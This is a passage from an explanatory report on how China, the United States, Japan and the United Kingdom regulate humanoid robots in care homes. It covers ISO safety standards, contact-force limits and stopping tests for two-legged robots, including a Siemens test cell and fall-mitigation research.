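In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the ministry (MIIT) asks for opinions on whether to start the nine projects, with a comment period from 3 to 9 December. Many press reports call the proposal a draft standard, but the drafters still have to write and agree the binding text. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives a drafting period of 18 months for each standard, which would mean mid-2028 at the earliest. The proposal binds nobody until then, but afterwards it would be illegal to sell a humanoid that failed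 the standard, and regulators could enforce this through inspections and penalties.

Some of the requirements will be much easier to enforce than others. An inspector can check whether the switch stops the emotional mode, but "excessive" companionship has no obvious measure, and a friendly voice that comforts one lonely resident may make another dependent. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. These companies know the technology, but at least one also sells the kind of companionship that the standard would limit.

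Consent is a harder problem in a care home, where a humanoid that helps a resident stand has to hold her, perhaps under the arms. The press accounts do not define "intimate" contact, but if it includes this kind of help, the robot would need her confirmation first. For a resident with dementia, the standard would have to specify whether a relative or nurse may confirm on her behalf, and whether one confirmation covers every later lift. It should also specify who may turn the emotional mode back on after a resident has switched it off.

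The other eight proposed standards may matter more for injuries. Stan lists electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The data recording standard could require the logs that the register lacks. The mechanical safety standard is the natural place for a rule on what a walking robot must do when its power fails.

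### The United States: duties that depend on use

American law has no single approval process for robots. According to Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, several agencies have partial authority and none is in charge.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. Makers can sell most low-risk devices after registering with the agency. For most medium-risk devices, they must first show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A humanoid that lifts patients might have no similar device to compare it with, and its maker would then need a slower review for new types of device. A robot that only carries trays is not a medical device, and the FDA has generally not applied its device rules to simple medicine reminders.

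The FDA's approach has one clear advantage for robots that change after sale, because a maker can submit a plan for future software changes and get whole categories of them approved in advance. An outside reviewer reads the plan. EU machinery law also treats planned updates more leniently than unplanned ones, but the manufacturer often assesses its own plan.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission covers products for homes, including humanoids marketed to families. It does not approve products before sale, but it can seek a recall of a dangerous one. Ingold found that the Commission had not completed any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots, and that it accepts in its own reporting that testing before sale is not enough for products that learn from their owners. Its authority over robots in care homes is less certain, because a model sold only to institutions may not be a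 consumer product.

In the United States, workplace safety law protects care-home staff from robots but does not cover residents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies mainly on employers' general duty to remove recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm workers. Residents depend on care-home law instead. Nursing homes that take part in the federal Medicare and Medicaid programmes must keep residents' surroundings as free of accident hazards as possible and supervise residents adequately. States license and inspect these homes and set most of the rules for assisted-living homes. None of this amounts to approval of the robot, although an inspector could object to how a home uses it.

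States add their own rules on data and AI. In Illinois, a company needs written consent before it collects biometric identifiers such as face scans, and each violation can cost it $1,000 to $5,000. This rule could apply to a humanoid that recognises residents' faces before reminding them to take medicine, unless the law's exemption for health-care information applies. As of March 2026, Colorado's law on high-risk AI was due to take effect on 30 June. It requires developers to manage risks and assess impacts. The federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the Senate has rejected a ten-year ban on them.

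Ingold names no federal or state law written for humanoids, and he thinks new federal rules are unlikely under the current administration. His article is an opinion piece about robots in homes and does not survey all pending bills. Still, the agencies he describes can mostly act on a non-medical robot only after it has gone on sale.

### Japan: voluntary certificates and public money

In Japan, where Charm Care is testing its two-legged humanoid, the maker of a non-medical care robot does not need a safety certificate for the whole machine. Compulsory requirements apply to some electrical parts, such as chargers. Makers can pay an independent body to certify the robot against ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots. The Japan Quality Assurance Organization issued such a certificate in 2014 for Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed, half of which becomes a wheelchair.

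In Japan, robots intended for medical use must go through the procedure for medical devices. Makers must notify the authorities of the lowest-risk devices, while riskier ones need either a certificate from a registered private body or government approval after a review by the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency. The Japanese company Cyberdyne obtained medical approval in 2015 for one version of HAL, a powered suit that helps people move their legs, and sells other versions for non-medical use. A humanoid maker could divide its range in the same way.

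In Japan, public money probably influences care homes more than certification does. The economy and health ministries list priority fields for care technology. Since April 2025 there have been nine, including moving residents, monitoring them and supporting people with dementia. Prefectures subsidise purchases in these fields. Under recent terms, the subsidy was generally capped at ¥1 million for a device that helps to move or bathe residents and ¥300,000 for most others. The list describes devices by function, so a general-purpose humanoid may not fit it well.

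Since 2024, Japan's long-term care insurance has also paid extra to homes that use technology to work more efficiently, and some of these homes may operate with slightly fewer staff if they show that care does not suffer. The policy makes sense in a country short of care workers, but it can leave fewer people nearby to intervene when a humanoid robot makes a mistake.

### The United Kingdom: old machinery rules and a proposal for a regulator

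Great Britain still applies machinery regulations from 2008, which are based on the directive that the EU is replacing in January 2027. They have no category for self-evolving behaviour, so a manufacturer can assess its own humanoid even if a learned vision system makes the robot stop for people. Great Britain also accepts the EU's CE mark on machinery, so many manufacturers don't need a second procedure. Northern Ireland follows EU rules for goods. A 2025 law on product regulation lets ministers update the British rules, but Modern Robotics' *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) found no sign in December 2026 that rules for humanoids were about to change.

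If the maker declares a medical purpose, the UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates the robot. Makers assess most of the lowest-risk devices themselves and register them with the agency. Riskier devices need a certificate from an independent approved body, although Britain also accepts many EU certificates.

In England, the Care Quality Commission registers and inspects care homes but does not approve their machines. Homes must use safe and suitable equipment, maintain it and obtain consent to care. If a resident cannot consent because of dementia, English law has a procedure for deciding in the resident's best interests. The proposed Chinese standard would still need such a procedure. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates.

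A humanoid that takes a resident's weight while helping them stand could plausibly count as lifting equipment under British workplace law. A competent person must examine equipment used to lift people at least every six months, and care homes already arrange this for hoists. New equipment with a recent declaration of conformity can skip the examination before first use, so the first independent check might come only after the robot has worked with residents for months.

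In 2025 the Institution of Mechanical Engineers published *Automating the Home*, a report on robots that provide company or help with daily life, co-led by Massimiliano Zecca of Loughborough University. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* argues that Britain has no clear framework for such robots in people's homes. It sets out nine recommendations:

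1. Write safety standards for homes, based on models such as ISO 13482, and enforce them through legislation and certification.
2. Issue national guidelines on ethics and consent, with an advisory group to oversee them.
3. Design robots around the person, and give users a way to complain.
4. Strengthen data protection through encryption, secure storage and informed consent.
5. Increase funding for research and for robots designed together with users and care professionals.
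6. Educate the public and train care staff.
7. Make robots work with health-care systems and smart-home devices.
8. Test and certify robots regularly, and monitor their safety nationally.
9. Create a dedicated regulator for service and assistive robots.

The report deals with private homes, and its examples include the ElliQ companion device and Amazon's Alexa, which don't pose a humanoid's risk of falling on someone. Care homes have trained staff and are inspected, so the gap there is smaller. The first and eighth recommendations would still help care homes most, because no British authority currently has to test a non-medical humanoid before or during use. A dedicated regulator is harder to justify while so few of these robots work in British care. It would overlap with the bodies that already cover medical devices, workplaces and care providers, and those bodies could probably share a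 testing scheme sooner than Parliament could create a new regulator.

The table compares who must approve the care-home humanoid before its first use. In each country the answer depends mainly on whether the maker declares a medical purpose.

| Country | Sold without a medical purpose | Sold as a medical device | The care home's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No authority approves the whole robot. The ethics and safety standards proposed in December 2026 would become conditions of sale | The medical products regulator registers medium- and high-risk devices. Low-risk ones need only a filing | Can insist on a robot from the national register |
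| United States | Nobody. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act after sale if the robot is a consumer product | The FDA clears or approves most medium- and high-risk devices. Most low-risk ones need only registration | Must control hazards to staff and residents. State inspectors check the home |
| Japan | Nobody for the whole robot. Certification to ISO 13482 is voluntary | A registered private body or the government, depending on risk. The lowest-risk devices need only a notification | Applies to the prefecture if it wants a subsidy |
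| United Kingdom | The manufacturer, through its own declaration of conformity | An approved body for riskier devices. The manufacturer for most low-risk ones, followed by registration | Must make sure that the equipment is safe and suitable, and may need six-monthly examinations if the robot lifts people |

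## What the technical safety standards cover and leave out

In most countries no authority approves a non-medical humanoid before it enters a care home, so the evidence that it is safe comes mainly from the manufacturer, who usually gathers it by following technical standards. Each standard covers only certain robots and places, and neither of the two most relevant ones fully covers a two-legged care robot. The published standard for care robots has no specific rules for a machine that needs power to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for such machines, but only for workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

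### The standard for care robots

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), better known as ISO 13482, covers three types of robot. A mobile servant robot moves around to fetch things or pass on information, a physical assistant robot adds to a person's strength or steadiness, and a person carrier robot transports someone. The care-home humanoid would count as a mobile servant robot when it brings a tray or gives a medicine reminder, and as a physical assistant robot when it helps a resident stand up. The standard covers both roles, including physical contact, as long as the robot is not a medical device. ISO reviewed it in 2020 and left it unchanged.

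The standard groups hazards under 15 headings. Some apply to almost any electrical machine, such as battery charging, stored energy, static electricity and electromagnetic interference. Others are more specific to robots that live among people:

- physical and mental stress
- the robot's motion, and contact with its moving parts
- incorrect autonomous decisions
- people failing to notice the robot
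- navigation errors

ISO 13482 gives little guidance on balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, notes that the standard calls for makers to minimise overturning and falling but refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. A wheelchair stays upright with its motor off, so those tests have little bearing on a robot that has to keep correcting its posture to stay upright.

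The 2014 edition also lacks full figures for the people most likely to use these robots. Its introduction suggests that future editions might include "more complete numeric data" for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women.

### What the revision changes

ISO's members voted in late 2024 on a draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). According to ISO, the final draft was ready for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and was still at that stage in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar advertisement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so publication may be close.

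The 2024 draft extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, all of which matter in a care home. It removes the clauses on robots that carry people. The draft also applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so a general-purpose humanoid would not be exempt just because the same model also works in factories.

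The list of main changes includes neither fuller data on older people nor rules for robots that balance actively. A footnote does warn makers to consider whether the figures in certain other standards, including one on how fast people approach machines, suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children". This is sensible, but it leaves each maker to find better figures.

Help with standing may even fit the new structure less well than the old one. The draft's detailed clause on hazards from assistive forces is in its chapter on wearable robots, such as powered suits. A humanoid that pulls a resident to her feet is not wearable, so its maker would have to rely on the general clauses on physical contact and stability.

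### Is the revision too weak?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), that safety depends on how the robot and the person affect each other. For example, a resident who sees the robot's arms coming may lean forward early, and the robot must then respond to a movement that it caused. Lee accepts that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictability and wrong decisions, but he objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

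The 2024 draft addresses part of this. Most of its hazard clauses, including the one on autonomous decisions, have a section on verification and validation. A compulsory annex sets out how well safety functions must perform, and another gives an example method for checking braking distance. A separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests for the 2014 edition. Lee's criticism is therefore weaker if he means that robot makers have no tests at all. But a braking test treats the person as an obstacle at a known distance, while Lee is concerned with people who react.

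The lack of enforcement is not peculiar to this standard, because all ISO standards are voluntary in themselves.

Lee's most convincing argument is about whose body and behaviour the standard treats as normal. He asks whose way of walking should set the baseline and who decides which risks are acceptable, and argues that the working groups do not systematically represent older people. These choices directly affect the engineering, since a robot tuned to the speed at which a healthy 40-year-old stands up may pull an 85-year-old off balance without exceeding any force limit.

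### The standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is the first international safety standard aimed at robots that need active control to stay upright. According to BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a notice from the British standards body, ISO took up the work because the standard for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not apply to factories.

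ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed the document in June 2026 as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that ISO had begun consulting the committee's members on it. A wider vote and final approval come later. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which points to publication around mid-2028. Work on a parallel European version began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, is to follow separately.

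The scope excludes robots in non-industrial settings, and a note refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for those. The maker of a walking care robot who turns to ISO 13482 is again left with the wheelchair tests. The scope also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by a person, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid even in a factory.

ISO could still have good reasons for starting with industry. Trained workers and controlled floors make the problem easier, and a method that works there can be adapted later. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, might eventually connect the two fields. In September 2025, Oitzman (2025) predicted in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that companies could not deploy humanoids in volume until 2027 at the earliest,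 because the standards would take another 18 to 36 months. But manufacturers shipped tens of thousands in 2026, although few went into care.

ISO has published a standard for measuring how well legged robots walk. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported in September 2026 that Chinese experts led the drafting and that the standard tests robots on stairs, slopes and around obstacles. It also assesses perception and decision-making. The tests measure performance, so they help a buyer compare two robots but do not determine whether either is safe beside a resident.

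### Where the contact limits come from

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its 2025 edition took nearly eight years and added requirements for collaborative applications, where people and robots share a space, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). In these applications, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead of a fence, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

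The best-known figures for how hard a robot may touch a worker come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. It divides the body into 12 regions and sets two kinds of limit.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 centimetres square, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the recorded values. This appears to mean that about three-quarters of the volunteers felt some pain before the pressure reached the limit.

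The force limits come from a review of 188 earlier sources and mark roughly where a minor injury, such as a bruise, becomes possible. When the robot traps a part of the body, the limit is 65 newtons for the face, 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) for the chest and 220 newtons for the thigh. For a brief impact, the limits are twice as high for most parts of the body but do not permit any blow to the head.

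To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body region. The combined mass μ is 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where m₁ is the moving mass of the robot and m₂ is the mass of the body region. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms would be allowed to hit the chest at up to 0.84 metres per second.

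A walking robot brings much more mass to a collision. The average humanoid weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller. If all of that moved as one rigid block, the permitted speed would fall to about 0.35 metres per second, below the 0.5 metres per second that China's new recommended standards suggest near people, as Qianlong reported. The comparison is rough, because the formula was made for robot arms and a humanoid's joints would absorb some of the blow. Still, it suggests that walking slowly is not enough by itself to keep a collision within limits meant for healthy workers.

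An 85-year-old in a care home is more vulnerable than the Mainz volunteers. Her skin may tear and her bones may break under a load that only bruises a younger person, and blood-thinning medicine can make a bruise serious. Pain is also a poor warning if she has nerve damage, or dementia that prevents her from reporting it. The most important gap is that the limits cover injury at the point of contact but not from a fall afterwards. A push that makes a healthy worker step back may knock down a resident who is leaning on a walking frame.

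The limits also apply to contact during shared work and give a designer little guidance on how to hold a person safely for half a minute. Prather and Keller write that helping an older person out of bed is "currently beyond the collaborative standard". Helping a resident out of a chair raises the same problem.

### Testing balance and software that changes

The IEEE study group had more than 60 members from industry, research and regulation. Its most important safety finding concerns how engineers rate safety functions, which is usually by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Industrial robots commonly need "performance level d" for their most critical functions, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running.

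This measure works well for an emergency stop, which either works or fails, but balance depends on what the robot is doing and what happens around it. A humanoid whose parts all work can still fall if a resident grabs its arm on a wet floor. Prather and Keller therefore recommend borrowing from the safety standards for self-driving cars, which also cover situations that a system cannot handle even though nothing has broken. They found no standard test for a balance function and propose a series of tests in which the robot is pushed, loaded, walked over uneven ground and made to fall.

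The group also advises against defining "humanoid" and would rather classify every robot by what it can do and where it works. In one example scale for mobility, a level 1 robot stays upright when switched off, a level 2 robot must balance, and a level 3 robot can also take steps. A care home could learn more from a mobility level on a data sheet than from the word "humanoid".

The group regards eldercare as one of the highest-stakes uses and lists the main risks as physical safety, emotional dependence, privacy and poor adaptation to people's bodies. It suggests building on ISO 13482 and IEC 80601-2-77. The second choice is odd because that standard covers surgical robots. IEC 80601-2-78, which covers medical robots for rehabilitation and for compensating for disability, would be a much better fit for robots that help people stand.

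The group is less worried about robots at reception desks, where it considers the physical risk manageable and is more concerned about privacy and excessive trust. That judgement is reasonable for a wheeled robot, but for a two-legged one it is hard to reconcile with the same report's warning that a falling humanoid of over 60 kilograms could trap a toddler or an older person. For robots on pavements, the group points to ISO 4448-1, a technical report that covers legged robots and proposes a "shy distance" for robots to keep from bystanders.

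These findings are expert judgements, and the group ran no tests of its own. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, broadly supports them. It found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology and that researchers write far more about physical safety than about standards.

Singapore's work concentrates on the software. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) grew out of a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives and names five gaps:

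1. data governance and privacy
2. the safety and reliability of AI
3. workplace safety
4. the ability of different makers' systems to work together
5. certification of quality and performance

The second gap is the most serious for a robot run by a foundation model. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore argue that even the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 mainly addresses robots that engineers program in advance, and that safety checks typically end when the robot starts work. An update can then change the robot's behaviour without anyone repeating the tests. The two organisations want standards for checking each update, monitoring for declining performance and keeping records for audits.

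They also warn that a system that is 95% accurate in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field. They cite no study for these figures, so the numbers are better read as an illustration than as a forecast for any particular robot. Because the workshop consulted industry, its list reflects what buyers and sellers need, which again raises Lee's question about who speaks for older people.

### The three tasks against the standards

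The table compares the care-home robot's tasks with each standard, assuming that the maker declares no medical purpose.

| Standard | Carrying meal trays | Helping a resident stand | Reminding a resident to take medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014), published | Covers collisions, navigation and general stability | Covers physical assistance and contact in general terms | Covers wrong autonomous decisions in general terms |
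| Revision of ISO 13482, final draft in June 2026 | Adds the use of lifts and cybersecurity | General contact rules apply. The detailed clause on assistive forces is for wearable robots | Adds data protection |
| ISO 25785-1, committee draft in June 2026 | Would cover balance, but not in a care home | Does not apply in a care home | Does not apply in a care home |
| ISO 10218 (2025) and ISO/TS 15066, published | Written for industry. The contact limits can serve as a reference, but they come from healthy adults | Holding a person is beyond them | Not relevant |
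| Hazards without specific rules in any published robot standard | A two-legged robot falling on a resident | The robot losing balance or power while it holds someone, and safe forces for a frail body | A wrong name, medicine or time, and a resident who stops checking for herself |

### What a maker can do meanwhile

A maker can still claim conformity with ISO 13482, and the claim would mean a good deal if the robot carried trays on a wide wheeled base. The standard allows protective measures it does not list if a risk assessment shows what the robot needs. According to BSI, a companion guide, ISO/TR 23482-2, applies the standard to all service robots and offers extra help to companies with little experience of risk assessment. In North America, makers can also have a robot tested against UL 3300, a safety standard for service robots.

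The maker of a two-legged robot has to supply the part of the safety case that the standards don't cover. It could use the committee draft of ISO 25785-1 to identify balancing hazards, use the new walking tests as supporting evidence, and add its own tests with the floors, loads and sudden grabs that the robot would encounter in a care home. It would also need lower contact limits than those for workers, with medical evidence to justify them. The draft may change before publication, and a maker cannot claim conformity with an industrial standard for a robot in a care home. It can instead offer a documented safety case that an independent testing body has examined.

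The revision of ISO 13482 includes an annex that matches its clauses to the EU's new Machinery Regulation. But European makers who follow the revised standard will get a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it under that regulation.

A certificate for a wheeled robot that carries trays is not evidence that a walking version of the same robot can safely help someone out of a chair. A care home should therefore ask which edition of the standard, which tasks and which type of base a certificate covers.

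## Engineering tests: why a walking robot cannot simply be switched off

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. A fixed fence protects people even if the control system fails, but an emergency stop protects them only if its electronics work. On most machines, the emergency stop simply cuts the power. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so engineers have to find another way to stop it and show that it works.

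### How engineers rate a safety function

A typical safety function has three parts: a sensor that detects a problem, a controller that determines whether the machine must stop, and a switch or brake that stops it. Engineers call a fault in any of these parts a dangerous failure if it would leave the machine running after it should have stopped. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related controls, defines five performance levels based on the hourly probability of such a failure. Industrial robots are usually required to meet level d.

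| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | Less than 1 in 10 million | More than 1,140 years |

A parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), runs from 1 to 3 for machinery. SIL 2 corresponds roughly to level d and SIL 3 to level e.

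Nobody can test a machine for a thousand years, so engineers calculate these figures from data about the parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs: how far the circuit duplicates its critical parts, how long each channel lasts before it fails dangerously, what share of dangerous faults the self-checks catch, and how well the duplicated parts resist a single cause disabling them all. This works for a contactor, the heavy switch that connects a motor to its power supply, because manufacturers know roughly how many operations it survives, but no one has comparable data for a neural network that keeps a robot upright.

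Another standard, EN 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power.
- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

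### What happens when the power goes

An industrial arm stands on a fixed base, and when it loses power its brakes lock the joints, so it stays still without electricity or software. A walking robot that loses power collapses. The term "fail-passive gap" for this difference comes from Ding and colleagues, four engineers at Siemens.

Going limp also appears to be one of the worst ways to fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways of falling for the Unitree G1, and accelerations and joint forces were highest when the motors gave no torque. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a completely uncontrolled fall scored worst on all three damage measures. Both papers measured damage to the robot, not injury to people it might fall on.

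A rough calculation shows the danger a falling robot poses to people. If a humanoid of average weight, 66 kilograms, has its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, a fall to the floor releases nearly 600 joules. The same robot walking at 0.5 metres per second carries only about 8 joules, so making it walk more slowly would barely reduce the energy of a fall. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses the same kind of spring model as ISO/TS 15066 to work out how much energy a collision may put into the body. With that specification's chest stiffness and its limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow, the model gives a limit of about 1.6 joules. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's own joints, but 1% of it would be over three times that limit.

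Agility Robotics met this problem with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Agility once added an external safety controller to Digit, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if communication with the controller failed.

### The Siemens test cell

To find exactly where certification fails, Ding and colleagues built a safety system from certified industrial parts around a G1 robot. The robot picked up a one-inch cube, carried it between two points on a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor blocked most of the edge of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain, a row of infrared beams, guarded the open side.

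If a person breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends a stop command by radio. Software on the robot's computer receives it and tells the balance controller to bring the robot to a standing halt. The robot cannot move again until an operator resets the system by hand. The robot also halts if the radio messages stop arriving. It also had a laser-based obstacle stop, but the engineers left this out of the safety argument because they had not established how reliable it was.

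For failure rates, the study cites a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop. The table sets that example beside the humanoid cell.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours in the ordinary example | Equivalent in the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | Light curtain and emergency stop, which engineers can rate in the usual way |
| Evaluation | 5.0 | Safety controller, which engineers can also rate |
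| Reaction | 1.45, for two contactors that cut the power | Radio reception, an ordinary computer and the balance controller, with no known failure rate |
| Whole chain | 7.35, well within level e | No figure possible |

The ordinary example would fail dangerously about once in 15,500 years of continuous running. This rate is low partly because the last step is two switches that engineers understand very well. The humanoid cell has no such switches because opening them would make the robot fall.

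The robot's own reaction to a stop command cannot be certified for several reasons. The G1's computer is not safety-rated. Its balance controller is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails or how it behaves when a sensor drops out. An abrupt halt can also tip the robot over. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. It must keep balancing after it stops, so a software fault a minute later could make it fall beside the person it stopped for.

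The engineers do not claim level e or SIL 3 for the complete system, and they present the failure rates as an illustration of the method, not as values for their own cell. They tentatively liken the standing halt to a category 1 stop, but by the definitions above it looks closer to category 2, because the motors stay powered after the robot has stopped. That would be a problem for the emergency stop, which must end with the power off.

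### How long the robot takes to stop

The study breaks the reaction time into steps.

| Step | Time in milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Chosen setting |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 | Measurement |
| Radio link carries the command | 30–39, with a cut-off at 192 | Measurement and chosen setting |
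| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 | Measurement from video |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which includes 39 milliseconds for the radio link. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the system tolerates, the total is about 1.27 seconds. In both cases, the part that nobody can certify, the robot's own stopping time, makes up most of the total.

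The engineers also cut communication in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The engineers left the full stopping-distance measurements, false alarms and long-term reliability to a later study.

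### From stopping time to distance

The reaction time determines how far the light curtain must stand from the danger. The formula comes from ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time the machine needs to stop. C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. The standard sets K at 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person. C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 128 millimetres.

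With the study's worst case of 1.1 seconds, S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres, or about 1.9 metres. With 1.27 seconds, the distance is nearly 2.2 metres. An arm that stopped in 0.3 seconds would need only 0.6 metres. Both humanoid distances exceed the shorter side of the test cell, so the curtain would have to stand well outside the workspace unless the robot stayed at the far end of the longer side.

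The robot can also walk towards the curtain while the person approaches from the other side. At 0.5 metres per second, it could close the gap between them by up to another 0.55 metres. Ding and colleagues therefore restrict where the robot may go and how fast.

A care-home corridor has no light curtain, so the robot's own sensors have to detect people. This calculation assumes, optimistically, that they do so as quickly and reliably as the curtain and radio link did, and it leaves out C. A visitor and the robot walking towards each other close the gap at 2.1 metres per second, so the robot must begin stopping when they are still 2.3 metres apart. If the visitor steps out of a bedroom one metre ahead, they meet in less than half a second, before the robot has stopped. The robot needs only 1.1 metres for a resident moving at 0.5 metres per second with a walking frame, but it cannot plan only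 for slow people.

A humanoid carrying a tray would stop for almost everyone it met if it kept these distances. Wheeled warehouse robots also stay safe mainly by keeping away from people. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that this approach does not carry over easily to humanoids, which have to balance and touch things to do their work.

The formula is also valid only if a stopped machine is harmless. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that topples from a standstill can hit someone about 1.7 metres away. The formula is no use when a robot helps a resident out of a chair, because the distance between them is zero.

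### Predicting whether a stop will work

One response is to have the robot check continuously whether it could still stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this at Carnegie Mellon University, with Siemens as a partner. They recorded a G1 as it moved objects, replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator, and triggered an emergency routine at each one to see whether the robot would reach a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. The network learned to predict the result from the robot's state, and they concentrated its training on the borderline cases where it made the most mistakes.

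On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, the share of unsafe moments it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7% on floors with unusually high friction, where an abrupt stop can make the robot trip over its own feet. A care home with both carpet and vinyl floors would have to account for this drop.

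Most of the unsafe moments in this task came from the arms hitting something during the stop while the legs stood still, so the results are better evidence about collisions at a conveyor than about falls. The researchers have not yet connected the network to the system that would trigger a stop.

Sun and colleagues nonetheless argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2, because a stricter setting recognised over 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. That setting also rejected 38% of safe moments. The 99% figure resembles the SIL 2 limit of one failure in a hundred uses, but that limit applies to functions needed less than once a year. A monitor that runs all the time has to meet the hourly limit instead, and accuracy in a simulator cannot establish an hourly failure rate. The later Siemens study, which shares three of its four authors with this one, more soundly describes the monitor's output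 as "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee".

### Falling with less force

If the robot is going to fall anyway, software can at least control how it falls. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the G1 in which one network predicts an unavoidable fall and another takes over the joints. In over 5,000 simulated falls, the system cut the average peak contact force by 68%, from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. The reduction was 59% compared with a simpler method that only makes the joints resist movement. On the real robot, the system reduced peak impulse by 22% compared with the simpler method.

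To protect the robot, SafeFall's training heavily penalised blows to the head and hands, which are expensive to repair, and encouraged landing on the torso and elbows. The training did not model people, so the robot may put out an elbow where a resident is sitting. Even the reduced force is more than four times the limit for a brief blow to a worker's chest, although a hard floor produces higher forces than a body would. The system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground.

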